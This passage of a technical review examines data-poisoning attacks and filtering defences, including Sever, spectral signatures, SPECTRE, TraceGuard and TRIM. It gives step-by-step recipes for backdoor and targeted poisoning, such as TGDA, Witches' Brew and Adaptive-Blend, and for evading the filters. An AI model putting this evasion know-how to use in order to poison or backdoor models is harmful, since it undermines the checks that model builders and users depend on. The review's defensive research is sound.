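The attacker can still choose the size of α and β. Large values give poisoned points short feature vectors but extreme responses, which a loss filter can catch. Small values give them ordinary responses but long feature vectors, which an L2 filter can catch. Diakonikolas and colleagues tuned α and β separately to avoid both extremes, and added a little noise to the features because this raised the error further.

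One of the data sets is synthetic, with 5,000 training points and 500 independent features of variance 1. Each response is a weighted sum of the features plus slight noise. If the true weights have length 1, s has a length of about 5,000, and each poisoned feature vector needs a length of about 1/(εβ). With 5% poison and β = 1, that length is 20, close to the typical clean vector's length of √500, or about 22. The response of −1 is also ordinary, so the points are normal by both filters' criteria. With 1% poison, the attacker would need either a length of 100 or a response about 4.5 standard deviations from the mean. This is consistent with the finding that the attack worked on the synthetic data only with about 2% poison or more.

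Sever detects the poison despite the trade-off because its score depends on the product of features and response. In the example with 5% poison, every poisoned gradient has length 20 and points in the same direction, whatever value the attacker chooses for α = β. Each poisoned point therefore scores about 400, while the clean points average about 3.

The other data set, for drug discovery, has 3,084 training compounds described by 410 features, and the model predicts how active each compound is against a protein. Diakonikolas and colleagues compared Sever against using no defence and against four filters that delete points with unusual features, a high loss, a long gradient, or a gradient far from the average. They also tried RANSAC, a classical method that fits models to random subsets, hoping to find one without outliers. Such subsets are rare in high dimensions. If 5% of the points are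 bad, a random subset of 410 points is clean about once in a billion draws.

Sever and the filters each ran for four rounds and deleted ε/2 of the points per round. Against attacks tuned to defeat the baselines, Sever outperformed them from about 1.5% poison on the synthetic data and 5.5% on the drug data. With 10% poison on the drug data, its mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the baselines and 1.23 without an attack. Most of the baselines did worse than no defence because they mainly deleted good points, which increased the poison's share of the data.

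Diakonikolas and colleagues then tuned α and β to harm Sever itself as much as possible, and on the drug data its error stayed fairly small. This adaptive attack was limited because the attacker could adjust only two numbers and always aimed for roughly the zero model, which lies a fixed distance from the true model and therefore requires a large total gradient from the poisoned points. A target closer to the true model would need smaller gradients and might do more damage after filtering.

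### Support vector machines and spam

For SVMs, Diakonikolas and colleagues used a synthetic data set with 500 features and the Enron spam data. At each poison fraction from 0.5% to 3%, they ran the attack with many settings and recorded the worst result for each defence.

Every defence ran for two rounds, with the number of deletions adjusted for unequal classes. Suppose a data set has 1,000 emails in one class and 3,000 in the other, and the attacker adds 120 emails, all to the smaller class. Deleting 3% of each class would remove only about 30 emails from the smaller one, too few to catch all 120 even with perfect scores. The adjusted rule removes about 12% of each class over the two rounds, which is enough to catch all 120 but also deletes about 360 genuine emails from the larger class.

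The experiments on synthetic data covered 56 attack settings at each poison fraction. Under the settings that most harmed the loss filter, 1.5% poison pushed its error above 30%, while Sever's error stayed close to the 5.8% obtained without poison. Under the settings that most harmed Sever, its error reached at most 9.05%, well below the loss filter's error on the same poison.

On Enron, they tried 96 settings. With 1% poison, Sever's worst error was 7.34%, or about 76 of the 1,035 test emails. The baselines' worst errors ranged from 13.43% to 20.48%. An SVM trained on clean data has an error of about 3%, so Sever prevented much but not all of the damage.

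With 3% poison, Sever's worst error rose to 13.53%, which was lower than any baseline's worst error but more than four times the clean error. Diakonikolas and colleagues examined all the attacks at this level, which they now count as 48 rather than 96 without explaining the difference. Sever's error stayed at or below 7% on 42 of them, but the other six raised it much more.

### Outliers that stay hidden

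The six attacks exploited a gap in step 2. An SVM point with a margin above 1 has a gradient of zero, so Sever measures no influence from it. Some of the poisoned emails had margins above 1 after the first round of training, because other poisoned emails had shifted the model so far that it classified them as the attacker had labelled them. Once Sever deleted the poisoned emails it could detect and retrained, the model shifted back, the remaining ones no longer fitted it, and their gradients were no longer zero.

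Two rounds were too few to deal with this. Suppose 124 poisoned emails share a label, and the defender can detect 40 of them at first and the other 84 only after the first round. If the defender deletes 62 emails from that class in each of two rounds, the first round removes the 40 detectable ones and 22 genuine emails. The second removes 62 of the remaining 84, which leaves 22 poisoned emails in the training set. Three rounds of 41 deletions, nearly the same total, would remove only one genuine email and leave two poisoned ones.

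Diakonikolas and colleagues reran the six attacks with three rounds and fewer deletions per round. The error was then at most 7.4% for each attack.

Koh and colleagues did not design their attacks with Sever in mind, so these layers were unplanned. An attacker who knew that the defender would stop after three rounds could try to arrange a fourth layer, but that last layer would have to cause the damage alone. If the attacker divided 124 emails equally into four layers, the last would contain only 31, or 0.75% of the clean data. The version of Sever in the theorem has no fixed number of rounds, so extra layers would mainly make it run longer.

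### How demanding the test was

The experiments set a higher standard than most earlier tests of filters. The attacks came from a method designed to evade defences, and Diakonikolas and colleagues reported the worst result from dozens of settings rather than an average. They also published the failure at 3% and found its cause.

However, in the attacks on SVMs, the attacker optimised each set of poisoned points to pass other filters, and the experimenters then chose the set that hurt Sever most. An attack optimised against Sever would limit the poisoned points' scores during the optimisation, as the attacks on the L2 and slab filters do. Trying more settings is a poor substitute, because the attacker is still trying to evade the other filters.

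The baselines' worst errors on Enron did not all come from the same attack, and at least one simpler filter did reasonably well against each attack. Sever's advantage is that the defender doesn't have to guess which attack is coming, but the experiments don't rule out that a combination of simple filters would have done about as well. The slab, SVD and k-NN filters were not among the baselines.

These error rates are not directly comparable with the 24% error that a single attack could cause while getting past five filters on the same data. The two results seem at odds, but the studies used different defences. Two of the baselines in the Sever experiments score data points by their gradients, which the attacks of Koh and colleagues were not designed to control. The defender in those experiments also retrains and deletes points twice, and removes a share of each class that depends on the class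 sizes.

Jacob Steinhardt is an author of both papers, and of the earlier paper that introduced the min-max attack and its certificate. His involvement probably helped the authors run the attacks properly, which matters because a badly tuned attack makes any defence look good. But it also means the first test of Sever on these attacks was not independent.

Sever has another weakness that an attacker could use. Its theorem requires the clean gradients to have low variance in every direction, but Diakonikolas and colleagues note that real data often have high variance in a few directions. In the worked example, suppose the clean gradients had a variance of 10 in a direction unrelated to the poison, perhaps because a mailing list uses unusual vocabulary. The poison produces a variance of only 5.5 in its own direction, so Sever would examine the mailing list's direction first and delete genuine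 emails. A defender with a fixed number of rounds might use them up before reaching the poison.

### Later attacks, on neural networks

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) tested Sever on their total gradient descent ascent (TGDA) attack in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. Gautam Kamath is also an author of Sever, so this test was not fully independent either.

TGDA uses the same gradient as the influence attack. But instead of moving the poisoned points themselves, the attacker adjusts a second neural network, the generator, that turns clean images into poisoned ones:

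1. The attacker trains the generator to reproduce clean images, so that its output starts out looking normal.
2. They adjust the generator by one step in the direction that raises the defender's loss on held-out images.
3. They train a copy of the defender's model for 20 steps on the clean and poisoned images together, and return to step 2.
4. When the loop ends, they produce all the poisoned images in one pass, with their original labels, and train a new model from scratch to measure the damage.

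The attacker does not need the test data, because they set aside 30% of the training images for step 2. On MNIST, this leaves 42,000 handwritten digits, so 3% poison means 1,260 images. The amount of computation does not grow with the number of poisoned images, because the attacker adjusts only the generator. Against a small convolutional network, TGDA took 75 hours and lowered accuracy by 1.11 percentage points. An older gradient attack that builds its points one at a time took 2,153 hours and lowered accuracy by 0.09 points.

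The improved min-max attack did even less damage than this older gradient attack, lowering accuracy by 0.06 points. It relies on decoys made by flipping labels, and flipped labels have little effect on neural networks. Even when Lu and colleagues added as many mislabelled images as there were clean ones, accuracy fell by no more than 0.1 points.

TGDA has no explicit constraint for evading filters. Its first step makes the poisoned images resemble clean ones, and it also increased the damage. When Lu and colleagues left that step out, the drop for the convolutional network shrank from 1.11 to 0.41 points, and the images looked different from genuine digits.

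In 2023, Lu and colleagues ran Sever against gradient cancelling, their extension of the KKT attack. In both papers, their version of Sever deletes as many points as the attacker added, with no allowance for clean points that score highly. The table gives the loss of accuracy on MNIST, in percentage points, with 3% poison. In the clipped attack, the attacker keeps pixel values within the range of the clean images.

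| Attack and defence | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| TGDA, no defence | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1.11 |
| TGDA, Sever | 2.13 | 1.32 | 0.98 |
| Gradient cancelling, no defence | 22.79 | 6.10 | 9.55 |
| Gradient cancelling, Sever | 12.81 | 3.22 | 5.55 |
| Clipped gradient cancelling, no defence | 11.28 | 3.25 | 5.87 |
| Clipped gradient cancelling, Sever | 9.66 | 2.26 | 4.36 |

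Sever reduced the damage from TGDA by about a quarter for logistic regression and an eighth for the two neural networks. Lu and colleagues describe this reduction as significant, but it is modest. For the convolutional network, it amounts to 13 of the 10,000 test images. Sever still did better than the other defences they tried. Deleting the 3% of points with the highest loss, for example, reduced the damage to the convolutional network only from 1.11 to 1.10 points.

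Sever removed a larger share of the damage from gradient cancelling, between 42% and 47%, probably because this attack targets models much further from the clean one. The clean gradient at such a model is large, so the poisoned points need large gradients to cancel it, which Sever can detect. TGDA moves the model only a little and needs much smaller gradients. Clipping the pixels had a similar effect. It weakened the attack, but Sever then removed only 14% to 30% of the remaining damage.

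The same reasoning explains why Sever did worse when there was more poison. With 10% poison instead of 3%, each poisoned point needs less than a third of the push to reach the same target, so its score falls by a factor of about 11. Against logistic regression, 10% poison lowered accuracy by 63.83 percentage points without a defence and by 59.79 with Sever.

None of these attacks was designed to defeat Sever. Lu and colleagues suggested in 2022 that defeating it might require a special design, such as an explicit constraint on the singular value. If the poison cancels an average clean gradient of g at the target model, it adds about ‖g‖²/ε to the variance in that direction. An attacker trying to evade Sever would therefore look for a target model with a high test error where ‖g‖ is below about σ√ε, the same limit as in Sever's theorem.

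A target model with halved weights is less confident and easier to reach, so it probably needs weaker pushes from the poison, which would make the poison harder for Sever to find. Lu and colleagues tested Sever only with the original targets.

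## Backdoors and targeted attacks that hide in a neural network's features

The attacks tested on Sever all lower a model's accuracy on ordinary test data, so a defender can at least notice that something is wrong. A model with a backdoor still does well on ordinary test data. For example, a network could classify every traffic sign correctly except a stop sign with a yellow sticker on it, which it would classify as a speed limit sign. Ordinary test photos don't contain the sticker, so the defender has to find the poison in the training data.

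Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, planted such backdoors in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photos split equally among ten classes. In one case, they took photos of aeroplanes, turned one pixel near the bottom right grey, labelled the photos "bird" and added them to the 5,000 real bird photos. They tried eight backdoors with 500 marked photos each, or 1% of the training data. After training, the network gave 90% to 100% of marked test photos the attacker's label. Its accuracy on unmarked photos stayed between 92% and 93%, the same as without poison.

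### Why the filters look at learned features

A CIFAR-10 photo consists of 3,072 numbers, and the backdoor's grey pixel changes three of them. Real bird photos differ from one another in almost all the rest. When Tran and colleagues applied their outlier score directly to the pixels, the backdoor's signal was too weak to detect.

The network amplifies that signal. Each layer turns the previous layer's output into more abstract features, and the network computes the label from the last layer's features. It has to learn to label a marked aeroplane as a bird, although everything else in the photo indicates an aeroplane. Training therefore gives the grey pixel a large effect on the features, which makes the marked photos' features differ from those of real birds.

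Tran and colleagues use this effect in a filter called spectral signatures:

1. The defender trains a network on all the data, including the poison.
2. For each class, they compute the features of every photo with that label, taken from a layer near the end of the network, and subtract the class average.
3. They find the direction in which these centred features have the largest total squared length.
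4. They score each photo by its squared projection on that direction and delete the highest-scoring photos.
5. They train a new network on the rest.

The score is the same as Sever's but uses features instead of gradients, and Jerry Li co-wrote both papers. Tran and colleagues report that several robust training methods, including Sever, could not reliably detect their poison. Those methods are designed to find points that damage accuracy, and backdoor poison does not damage it.

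The defender needs an upper limit on the number of poisoned photos per class and deletes 1.5 times that number. They don't know which class the attacker has chosen, so they do this in every class. With a limit of 500 and ten classes, they delete 7,500 photos, 750 from each class, to remove at most 500 poisoned ones.

The method comes with a condition under which it works. Suppose a share ε of the photos in a class are poisoned, and the features of the clean and the poisoned photos each have a variance of at most σ² in every direction. Let D be the distance between the two groups' average features. If

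D² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then some threshold on the score separates the groups almost completely. Less than a share ε of the clean photos lie above it, and less than a share ε of the poisoned ones lie below it. The reason is that two groups at distance D add ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance along the line between them. At ε = 10%, the condition requires a distance of at least 7.7σ, which adds 5.4σ² to the variance, enough to make the leading direction point roughly from one group to the other. At ε = 1%, the distance has to be at least 24.5σ. An attacker can therefore escape the guarantee by using fewer photos or by bringing the two groups closer together.

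For each of the eight backdoors that used 500 poisoned photos, one round of deletion left between zero and seven of those photos. The retrained networks gave marked photos the attacker's label about as rarely as a network trained on clean data. The filter did worst against a backdoor that used 250 marked aeroplanes, leaving 57 of them. That backdoor was also the weakest before filtering, with a 74% success rate. This fits the idea that the features of poisoned and clean photos separate because the network has learned the trigger.

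Activation clustering, which Chen and colleagues proposed in the same year, looks for the two groups more directly. Tan and Shokri (2019) describe the method in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*. The defender collects the features of all inputs that the network assigns to one class, compresses them to 10 to 15 numbers each, and splits them into two clusters with the k-means algorithm. K-means returns two clusters even for a clean class, so the defender needs a further check. They train a new network without one of the clusters and use it to classify the photos they left out. If it classifies the "birds" in that cluster as aeroplanes, the cluster is probably poison.

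Both filters assume that poisoned and clean photos with the same label form separate groups in feature space. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, call this the latent separability assumption. Here the defender looks for a cluster of poisoned points, whereas in the attacks on linear classifiers a tight cluster looked normal to the k-NN and SVD filters.

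Researchers still build on spectral signatures. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies them to models of program code. Every attack configuration in the study had a success rate of 100%, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

### An attacker who trains the network

Tan and Shokri make the two groups overlap by changing how the network trains. Their attacker adds a second, smaller network, the discriminator, which receives the features of an input and guesses whether the input contains the trigger. The attacker trains the discriminator to guess correctly, and at the same time trains the main network to minimise

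(classification loss) − λ · (discriminator's loss).

The first term trains the main network on both the ordinary task and the backdoor. The second rewards it for producing features that the discriminator misclassifies, with λ between 10 and 50 in the experiments. If training succeeds, photos with and without the trigger have nearly the same distribution of features, so any filter that relies on a difference between them has little to detect.

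The experiments used CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of 39,209 training photos of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The trigger was a 4 × 4 pixel white square in the bottom right corner of 5% of the training photos. Tan and Shokri applied spectral signatures to an ordinary backdoored network and to one trained with the discriminator, then retrained on the remaining photos. The table shows the share of poisoned photos that remained after filtering. The random deletion column is calculated from the number of photos that the filter deletes.

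| Network and data | Random deletion | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor with discriminator | Its success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 54% | 1.7% | 63.0% | 97.3% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 54% | 2.4% | 46.9% | 97.3% |
| DenseNet, GTSRB | 31% | 1.5% | 68.5% | 89.9% |
| VGG, GTSRB | 31% | 0.6% | 54.4% | 90.3% |

In three of the four cases, the filter caught less poison than random deletion would have. The ordinary backdoor succeeded at most 1.5% of the time after retraining.

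Activation clustering also failed. Tan and Shokri measured its clusters with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect split and about 0 for a random one. The index was at least 0.98 for the ordinary backdoor but ranged from 0.0006 to 0.64 with the discriminator. They then deleted the cluster with the larger share of poison, which a real defender would have to identify, and retrained the model. The backdoor still succeeded 74% to 96% of the time.

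The attacker needs a lot of control for this. They have to train the network whose features the defender inspects, and the trigger photos must also be in the data that the defender uses for retraining. Cinà and colleagues describe a setting where something like this could happen, in which a user with too little computing power hands the whole training procedure to an outside party. But the poisoned photos are ordinary. If the defender trained their own network on the same data, their case would match the "ordinary backdoor" column, where the filter removed nearly all of them. A defender who has the computing power to retrain after filtering can probably also train their own network before it.

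### Rescaling the features

Like Sever, spectral signatures can miss the poison when the clean data have high variance in an unrelated direction. Suppose the features of real birds have a variance of 10 in one direction, because some birds are flying and others are sitting in trees, and a variance of 1 in every other direction. The poison raises the variance in one of those other directions to 6, which is still less than 10.

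SPECTRE (Hayase et al., 2021) corrects for this by estimating how the clean features vary, using a robust covariance estimate that a small share of bad points cannot change much. The defender then uses this estimate to rescale the features so that clean photos have a variance of about 1 in every direction. In the example, the direction that separates flying from sitting birds then has a variance of 1, while the poison's direction still has a variance of 6 and stands out.

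Qi and colleagues tested SPECTRE on CIFAR-10 against six earlier backdoor attacks, each with 150 poisoned photos. SPECTRE removed 96% to 100% of the poison and only 0.2% of the clean photos, while spectral signatures removed 54% to 98% of the poison and over 4% of the clean photos. In these tests, SPECTRE was by far the best of the filters that rely on poisoned and clean photos forming separate groups, so it was also the hardest test for an attacker who wants to merge those groups.

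### Trigger photos with correct labels

Qi and colleagues try to merge the groups by changing only the training data, which the defender then uses to train a network from scratch. They start from two explanations of why the groups separate. The network may learn such a strong signal for the trigger that it overwhelms everything else in the photo. It may also learn the backdoor as a shortcut, "trigger means bird", that ignores the rest of the photo, so a marked aeroplane's features have little in common with a real bird's.

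Their attack prevents the network from using the trigger as a shortcut. The attacker adds the trigger to photos from all classes, then gives some of them (the payload photos) the target label and leaves the others (the regularisation photos) with their correct labels. If the training data contain one cat photo with the trigger labelled "bird" and another labelled "cat", a network that relies on the trigger alone must get one of them wrong. To fit both, it has to combine the trigger with other details of the photo, which makes its features more mixed.

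The regularisation photos also weaken the backdoor, since they teach the network that the trigger often means nothing. The attacker makes up for this by using a weaker trigger in the training data than at test time. Qi and colleagues built two versions:

- In Adaptive-Blend, the trigger is a faint image laid over the whole photo. In training, it has an opacity of 15%, and each poisoned photo contains a random half of its 16 pieces. At test time, the attacker uses the whole image at 20%. There are as many regularisation photos as payload photos.
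- In Adaptive-Patch, the attacker has four small patches and puts one of them, partly transparent, on each training photo. At test time, they use two patches at once, fully opaque. There are twice as many regularisation photos as payload photos.

Varying the pieces and patches also scatters the poisoned photos in feature space, so they are less likely to form their own cluster.

The table compares these attacks with an ordinary patch and an ordinary blended trigger. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of the 150 payload photos that the filter removed, and the second is the backdoor's success rate after retraining. SCAn is another filter based on separate groups.

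| Filter | Ordinary patch | Ordinary blend | Adaptive-Blend | Adaptive-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / 99.9 | – / 89.0 | – / 76.5 | – / 97.5 |
| Spectral signatures | 98.0 / 1.3 | 53.8 / 58.6 | 13.3 / 62.0 | 10.0 / 93.1 |
| Activation clustering | 100 / 1.1 | 0 / 87.8 | 0 / 76.0 | 0 / 97.5 |
| SCAn | 99.1 / 1.0 | 0 / 87.8 | 0 / 78.2 | 0 / 97.5 |
| SPECTRE | 100 / 0.8 | 96.4 / 5.7 | 6.9 / 69.0 | 0 / 94.8 |

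The ordinary blended trigger already evaded activation clustering and SCAn, although it wasn't designed to. The adaptive design was needed to evade SPECTRE, which removed almost all the poison with the ordinary trigger but almost none with the adaptive one. Accuracy on ordinary photos stayed above 91% throughout.

Qi and colleagues removed parts of Adaptive-Blend to see what each contributed against SPECTRE. Without any regularisation photos, SPECTRE caught 67% of the payload, and the retrained network's backdoor worked only 9% of the time. SPECTRE caught 45% with 50 regularisation photos, 7% with 150, and none with 200 or more. But more regularisation photos also weakened the backdoor, and with 450 it succeeded only 56.5% of the time even without a filter. When the attacker kept the regularisation photos but used the same full-strength trigger in training and at test time, success without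 a filter dropped to 52%, and SPECTRE caught 28% of the payload.

Using less poison did not hide the ordinary blended trigger, since SPECTRE still removed 84% of the poison when there were only 50 photos. Using much more made even the adaptive attacks easier to detect, because with 1,000 payload photos the network learns a strong signal for the trigger despite the correctly labelled photos. The adaptive attacks therefore work only with a moderate amount of poison. Adaptive-Blend works with 300 altered photos, about 0.6% of CIFAR-10.

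Some difference remained between the poisoned and clean photos in feature space. Qi and colleagues found it by using their knowledge of which photos were poisoned to fit the best flat boundary between the two groups. A better filter might be able to use this difference, although a defender would have to find the boundary without that knowledge. Tan and Shokri's attacker can in principle remove the difference altogether. Qi and colleagues leave open whether an attacker who controls only the data could do the same.

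### Poison with no wrong labels and no trigger

In the backdoors described so far, at least some of the poisoned photos have the wrong label, so the network has to treat them differently from the rest of their true class. Poisoned photos with correct labels are harder to separate from clean ones by their features. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes an attack whose poisoned training photos have neither a visible trigger nor a wrong label, and tests spectral signatures against it. The test made detection easier by specifying which class contained the poison. Of 800 photos, 100 were poisoned, and the filter marked 135 as suspicious. Choosing 135 at random would catch about 17 of the poisoned photos. Spectral signatures caught none in most of the class pairs tested, and almost half in the best pair.

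*Witches' Brew* is a targeted attack of this kind, with no trigger at all. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, want a network to misclassify one particular photo, which they leave unaltered. In one example, the photo shows an otter, and the network should call it a Labrador. The simplest way would be to add the otter photo to the training data with the label "Labrador", but anyone who looked at it would see the mistake. Instead, the attacker slightly alters real photos of Labradors so that they have the same effect on training as the mislabelled otter:

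1. The attacker takes a network trained on clean data and keeps its weights fixed.
2. They compute the gradient that the otter photo would produce if its label were "Labrador".
3. They choose some Labrador photos and change their pixels so that the sum of their gradients points as nearly as possible in the same direction. No pixel value may change by more than a set limit, such as 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.
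4. At each step, they also shift, crop or flip the photos at random, because defenders usually do this during training and the changes have to survive it.
5. They repeat the procedure from eight random starting points and keep the best result.

The quantity they minimise is

1 − cos(gradient of the mislabelled target, sum of the poisoned photos' gradients),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two. Only the direction counts, because the length of the gradients changes greatly over the course of training.

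This attack is related to gradient cancelling, but the poison's gradients steer training in a chosen direction instead of stopping it at a chosen model. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the angle between the training gradient and the gradient of the loss on the otter labelled "Labrador" is below 90 degrees, a small enough training step also lowers that loss. The attacker can arrange this for only one set of weights, and the defender's network passes through many others. In a measurement on CIFAR-10, however, the two gradients stayed aligned on average throughout training on the poisoned data, whereas on clean data they pointed in opposing directions.

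With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and a pixel limit of 16, the attack succeeded in 90% of trials on newly initialised networks. In a comparable test against a defender who used random shifts, omitting them from step 4 reduced success from 91% to 33%. The attack changed accuracy on other CIFAR-10 photos by only about 0.1 percentage points. On ImageNet, which has over a million training photos, poisoning 0.05% of the data with a pixel limit of 8 worked 80% of the time.

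Geiping and colleagues also tested an outlier filter, on CIFAR-10 with 4% of the data poisoned. All 2,000 poisoned photos were in one class and made up 40% of it. When the filter deleted 10% of that class, or 500 photos, it removed 248 poisoned ones on average, while deleting 500 at random would remove 200. When it deleted 20%, it removed 467, while random deletion would remove 400. About 1,750 poisoned photos remained after the 10% deletion, and the attack had needed only 500 in the main experiments. In a small ImageNet test, Geiping and colleagues removed a random half of the training data and the attack still worked in all five runs, so losing some poisoned photos would probably not matter much.

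The poison passed the filter because its labels were correct and its pixels had changed very little, and in the network's features the poisoned photos lay about as far from the class centre as clean ones. The attacker had not optimised it to evade any filter. But the test covered only one type of filter and one dose, which was unusual. Poison that makes up 40% of a class influences the class average and is hardly rare. At 1% of the training set, it would make up only 10% of the class, and a filter might do somewhat better or worse.

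### Looking for traces the attack needs

The filters above look for a difference that a particular attack happens to leave behind, and attackers have learned to remove it. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is instead based on the properties a poisoned data set needs in order to work. For a small number of poisoned examples to change a model that learns mostly from clean ones, they must repeat some pattern often enough, and their gradients must reinforce one another. Hiding these properties should also weaken the attack.

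TraceGuard filters collections of images paired with text, such as captions. The defender computes features with public, already trained networks, so the poison cannot influence the feature space as it does when the defender trains on it. Suppose an attacker wants photos with a certain mark to count as bananas, and adds marked photos of dogs, cars and kitchens with captions that mention a banana. TraceGuard computes six quantities for each pair:

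- how similar the caption is to the captions of the ten most similar images, which is low for a dog with a banana caption,
- how similar the image is to the images that belong to the ten most similar captions,
- how far the result changes if one looks for similar images first and similar captions second, or the other way round,
- how much more the pair resembles its neighbours in one medium than it resembles the same neighbours in the other,
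- how often the most common phrase in the caption occurs in the whole collection,
- how much better the caption would fit those of similar images if one phrase were missing, such as "a banana".

Any of these can be unusual for reasons other than poisoning. TraceGuard therefore combines the quantities into five rankings and looks for pairs near the top of several of them. It uses the data to decide how many pairs to delete, so the defender does not need to know how much poison there is. It can also extend or narrow the selection to pairs that share a suspicious phrase.

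Li and colleagues tested the filter on 19 attack configurations. On average, it removed 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean pairs. The best of the three other filters in the comparison removed 46.9% of the poison and 23% of the clean data. When models were trained on the data that Li's filter kept, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time in 13 configurations, although in one of these the attack hardly worked even without a filter.

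Removing most of the poison did not always stop an attack, because the few examples that the filter missed could be enough for the attack to succeed. TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison from an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, but the attack still succeeded 94% of the time after training, about as often as with no filter. In a separate test, removing only the detected poison left a success rate of 79%, while removing all of the poison left less than 2%.

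Li and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows exactly how TraceGuard works and rewords the text, alters the images, or both. In one test, the attacker changed both the images and the text of an attack called BadCLIP++, using four alternative phrasings, and TraceGuard caught only 1% of the poison. But even without a filter, the altered attack succeeded only 8% of the time, down from 87%.

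In another result, an attack with a text trigger evidently depended less on its exact phrase than the theory suggests. Two alternative phrasings were enough to reduce the share of poison detected from 100% to 13%. They also raised the attack's success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%, about half the 31% that the original attack achieved without a filter.

TraceGuard also has trouble with small amounts of poison. When Li and colleagues varied the poison rate of BadCLIP++, the filter missed the poison at all four rates they tried between zero and 5%, the range most attacks in this literature use. Even without an attack, TraceGuard deleted 5% to 10% of the data in clean collections from a single source and 20% in a clean mixture of sources.

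## Stealthy poisoning of regression models and malware detectors

A regression label is a number, such as a machine's temperature, so it can be wrong by any amount, whereas a spam label is either right or wrong. If an attacker reports 74 degrees for a machine that ran at 71, the reading looks like ordinary measurement error. One such reading hardly affects the model, but thousands that err in the same direction shift its predictions.

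Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, designed an attack with industrial data from sensors and connected devices in mind. A plant often buys its sensors from one or two suppliers, so an attacker who can break into one sensor can break into many others with little extra effort. It then makes sense to falsify many readings slightly instead of a few by a lot. In the experiments, poisoned points make up as much as 45% of the whole training set, which is equivalent to 82% of the number of clean points.

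### Trading damage against detectability

Koh and colleagues treat the filters as fixed limits, which a poisoned point either passes or fails. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues replace these limits with a penalty that grows as a point becomes more suspicious. The attacker chooses the poison so as to

maximise α · (loss of the trained model on validation data) − (1 − α) · R,

where R measures how detectable the poison is, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the attacker sets. At α = 1 only the damage counts, and at low values the attacker mostly tries to stay hidden.

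With a penalty instead of fixed limits, the attacker doesn't have to know any filter's threshold. This is a better reason to use a penalty than the one Carnerero-Cano and colleagues give, which is that fixed limits taken from a particular defence can make the optimisation problem intractable. They can make the exact problem intractable, but the KKT attack found good approximate solutions in under a minute.

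To calculate R, the attacker trains a model on the clean data and measures σ, the standard deviation of its errors. They then shift the model's predictions up by σ and down by σ, and multiply the poison's losses under the two shifted models. For a single point at a distance r from the clean prediction, this gives

R = ½(r − σ)² · ½(r + σ)² = ¼(r² − σ²)².

R is zero when the point is exactly σ away, which is a normal distance for a genuine point, and it rises steeply further out. (In words, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues describe R as penalising points near these two bounds, but the formula favours them.)

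With a simpler penalty, such as the poison's loss under the clean model, the damage and the penalty would both grow roughly with r², so one would outweigh the other at every distance. The best position would then be either on the clean line or as far from it as possible. R grows with the fourth power of r, so the best position can lie in between.

The two goals also need a common scale. Suppose σ = 1, and an attacker who controls 20% of the training set places all of these points r above the clean line, with r at most 5. If the points are spread over the features like the genuine ones, the fitted line rises by 0.2r and the validation loss goes from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.02r². R is 2.25 at r = 2 and 144 at r = 5, which is far larger than the increase in loss, so the best r is only 1.2 even with α = 0.9. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues therefore divide R by its value in an attack with α = 1, and the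 validation loss by its value before the attack. The best r is then 1.5 for α = 0.1, 2.4 for α = 0.3 and 3.5 for α = 0.5. The validation loss rises by 9%, 24% and 50%, compared with 100% at r = 5.

The attacker finds the positions by gradient ascent, as in the influence attack, but gets the gradient by training the model briefly (30 to 70 steps for a linear model) and working backwards through those steps instead of calculating H⁻¹g. They know the clean training data and the type of model but not the defence. They measure the damage on validation data, so they don't need the test data.

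### How a filter can increase the damage

The best-known defence against poisoning of regression models is TRIM. The defender fits a model, keeps a fixed number of points with the smallest errors, refits the model on those points, and repeats this until the selection stops changing.

In the example, TRIM easily removes poison at r = 5. With α = 0.1, the poison is only 1.5 above the clean line and raises the fitted line by 0.3, so it lies 1.2 above the fitted line. If the genuine errors follow a bell curve, about a quarter of the genuine points are more than 1.2 from the fitted line, and most of those are below it. A defender who deletes the 20% of points with the largest errors therefore removes almost no poison and mainly deletes genuine points below the line. This raises the next fit to about 0.5 above the clean line, up from 0.3.

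Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested TRIM, Sever and Huber regression, which reduces the influence of points with large errors. The four data sets cover loan interest rates (3,361 training points with 88 features), heart disease (1,599 with 28), Boston house prices (253 with 13) and the energy use of household appliances (9,868 with 16). For each defence, they calculated the percentage reduction in test error compared with no defence. A negative figure means that the defence increased the error.

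Without a defence, the test error rose with α. Against the stealthiest attack, with α = 0.1, most defences made things worse. Even at α = 1, where the poison was easiest to see, some defences helped only when poison made up less than about 15% of the training set. Huber regression did poorly everywhere except on the appliance data. Sever had limited the damage from a simpler attack on ridge regression in its own tests, but those tests went no higher than 10% poison. Sever scores points by their gradients, so it doesn't single out poison whose errors and features, and therefore gradients, are ordinary.

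The attack also worked on small neural networks with two hidden layers, which Carnerero-Cano and colleagues trained on the loan and heart data. The networks had higher test errors under attack than the linear models, and on the loan data the defences generally helped them less.

These experiments probably make the defences look somewhat worse than they are. TRIM and similar methods require the user to set the number of points to delete in advance, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set it at 40% of the data throughout. With 10% poison, this setting deletes at least three times as many genuine points as poisoned ones. But it can't fully explain the defences' poor results, because in a small synthetic example they set the number to exactly match the poisoned points, and TRIM still began to miss some at about 24% poison.

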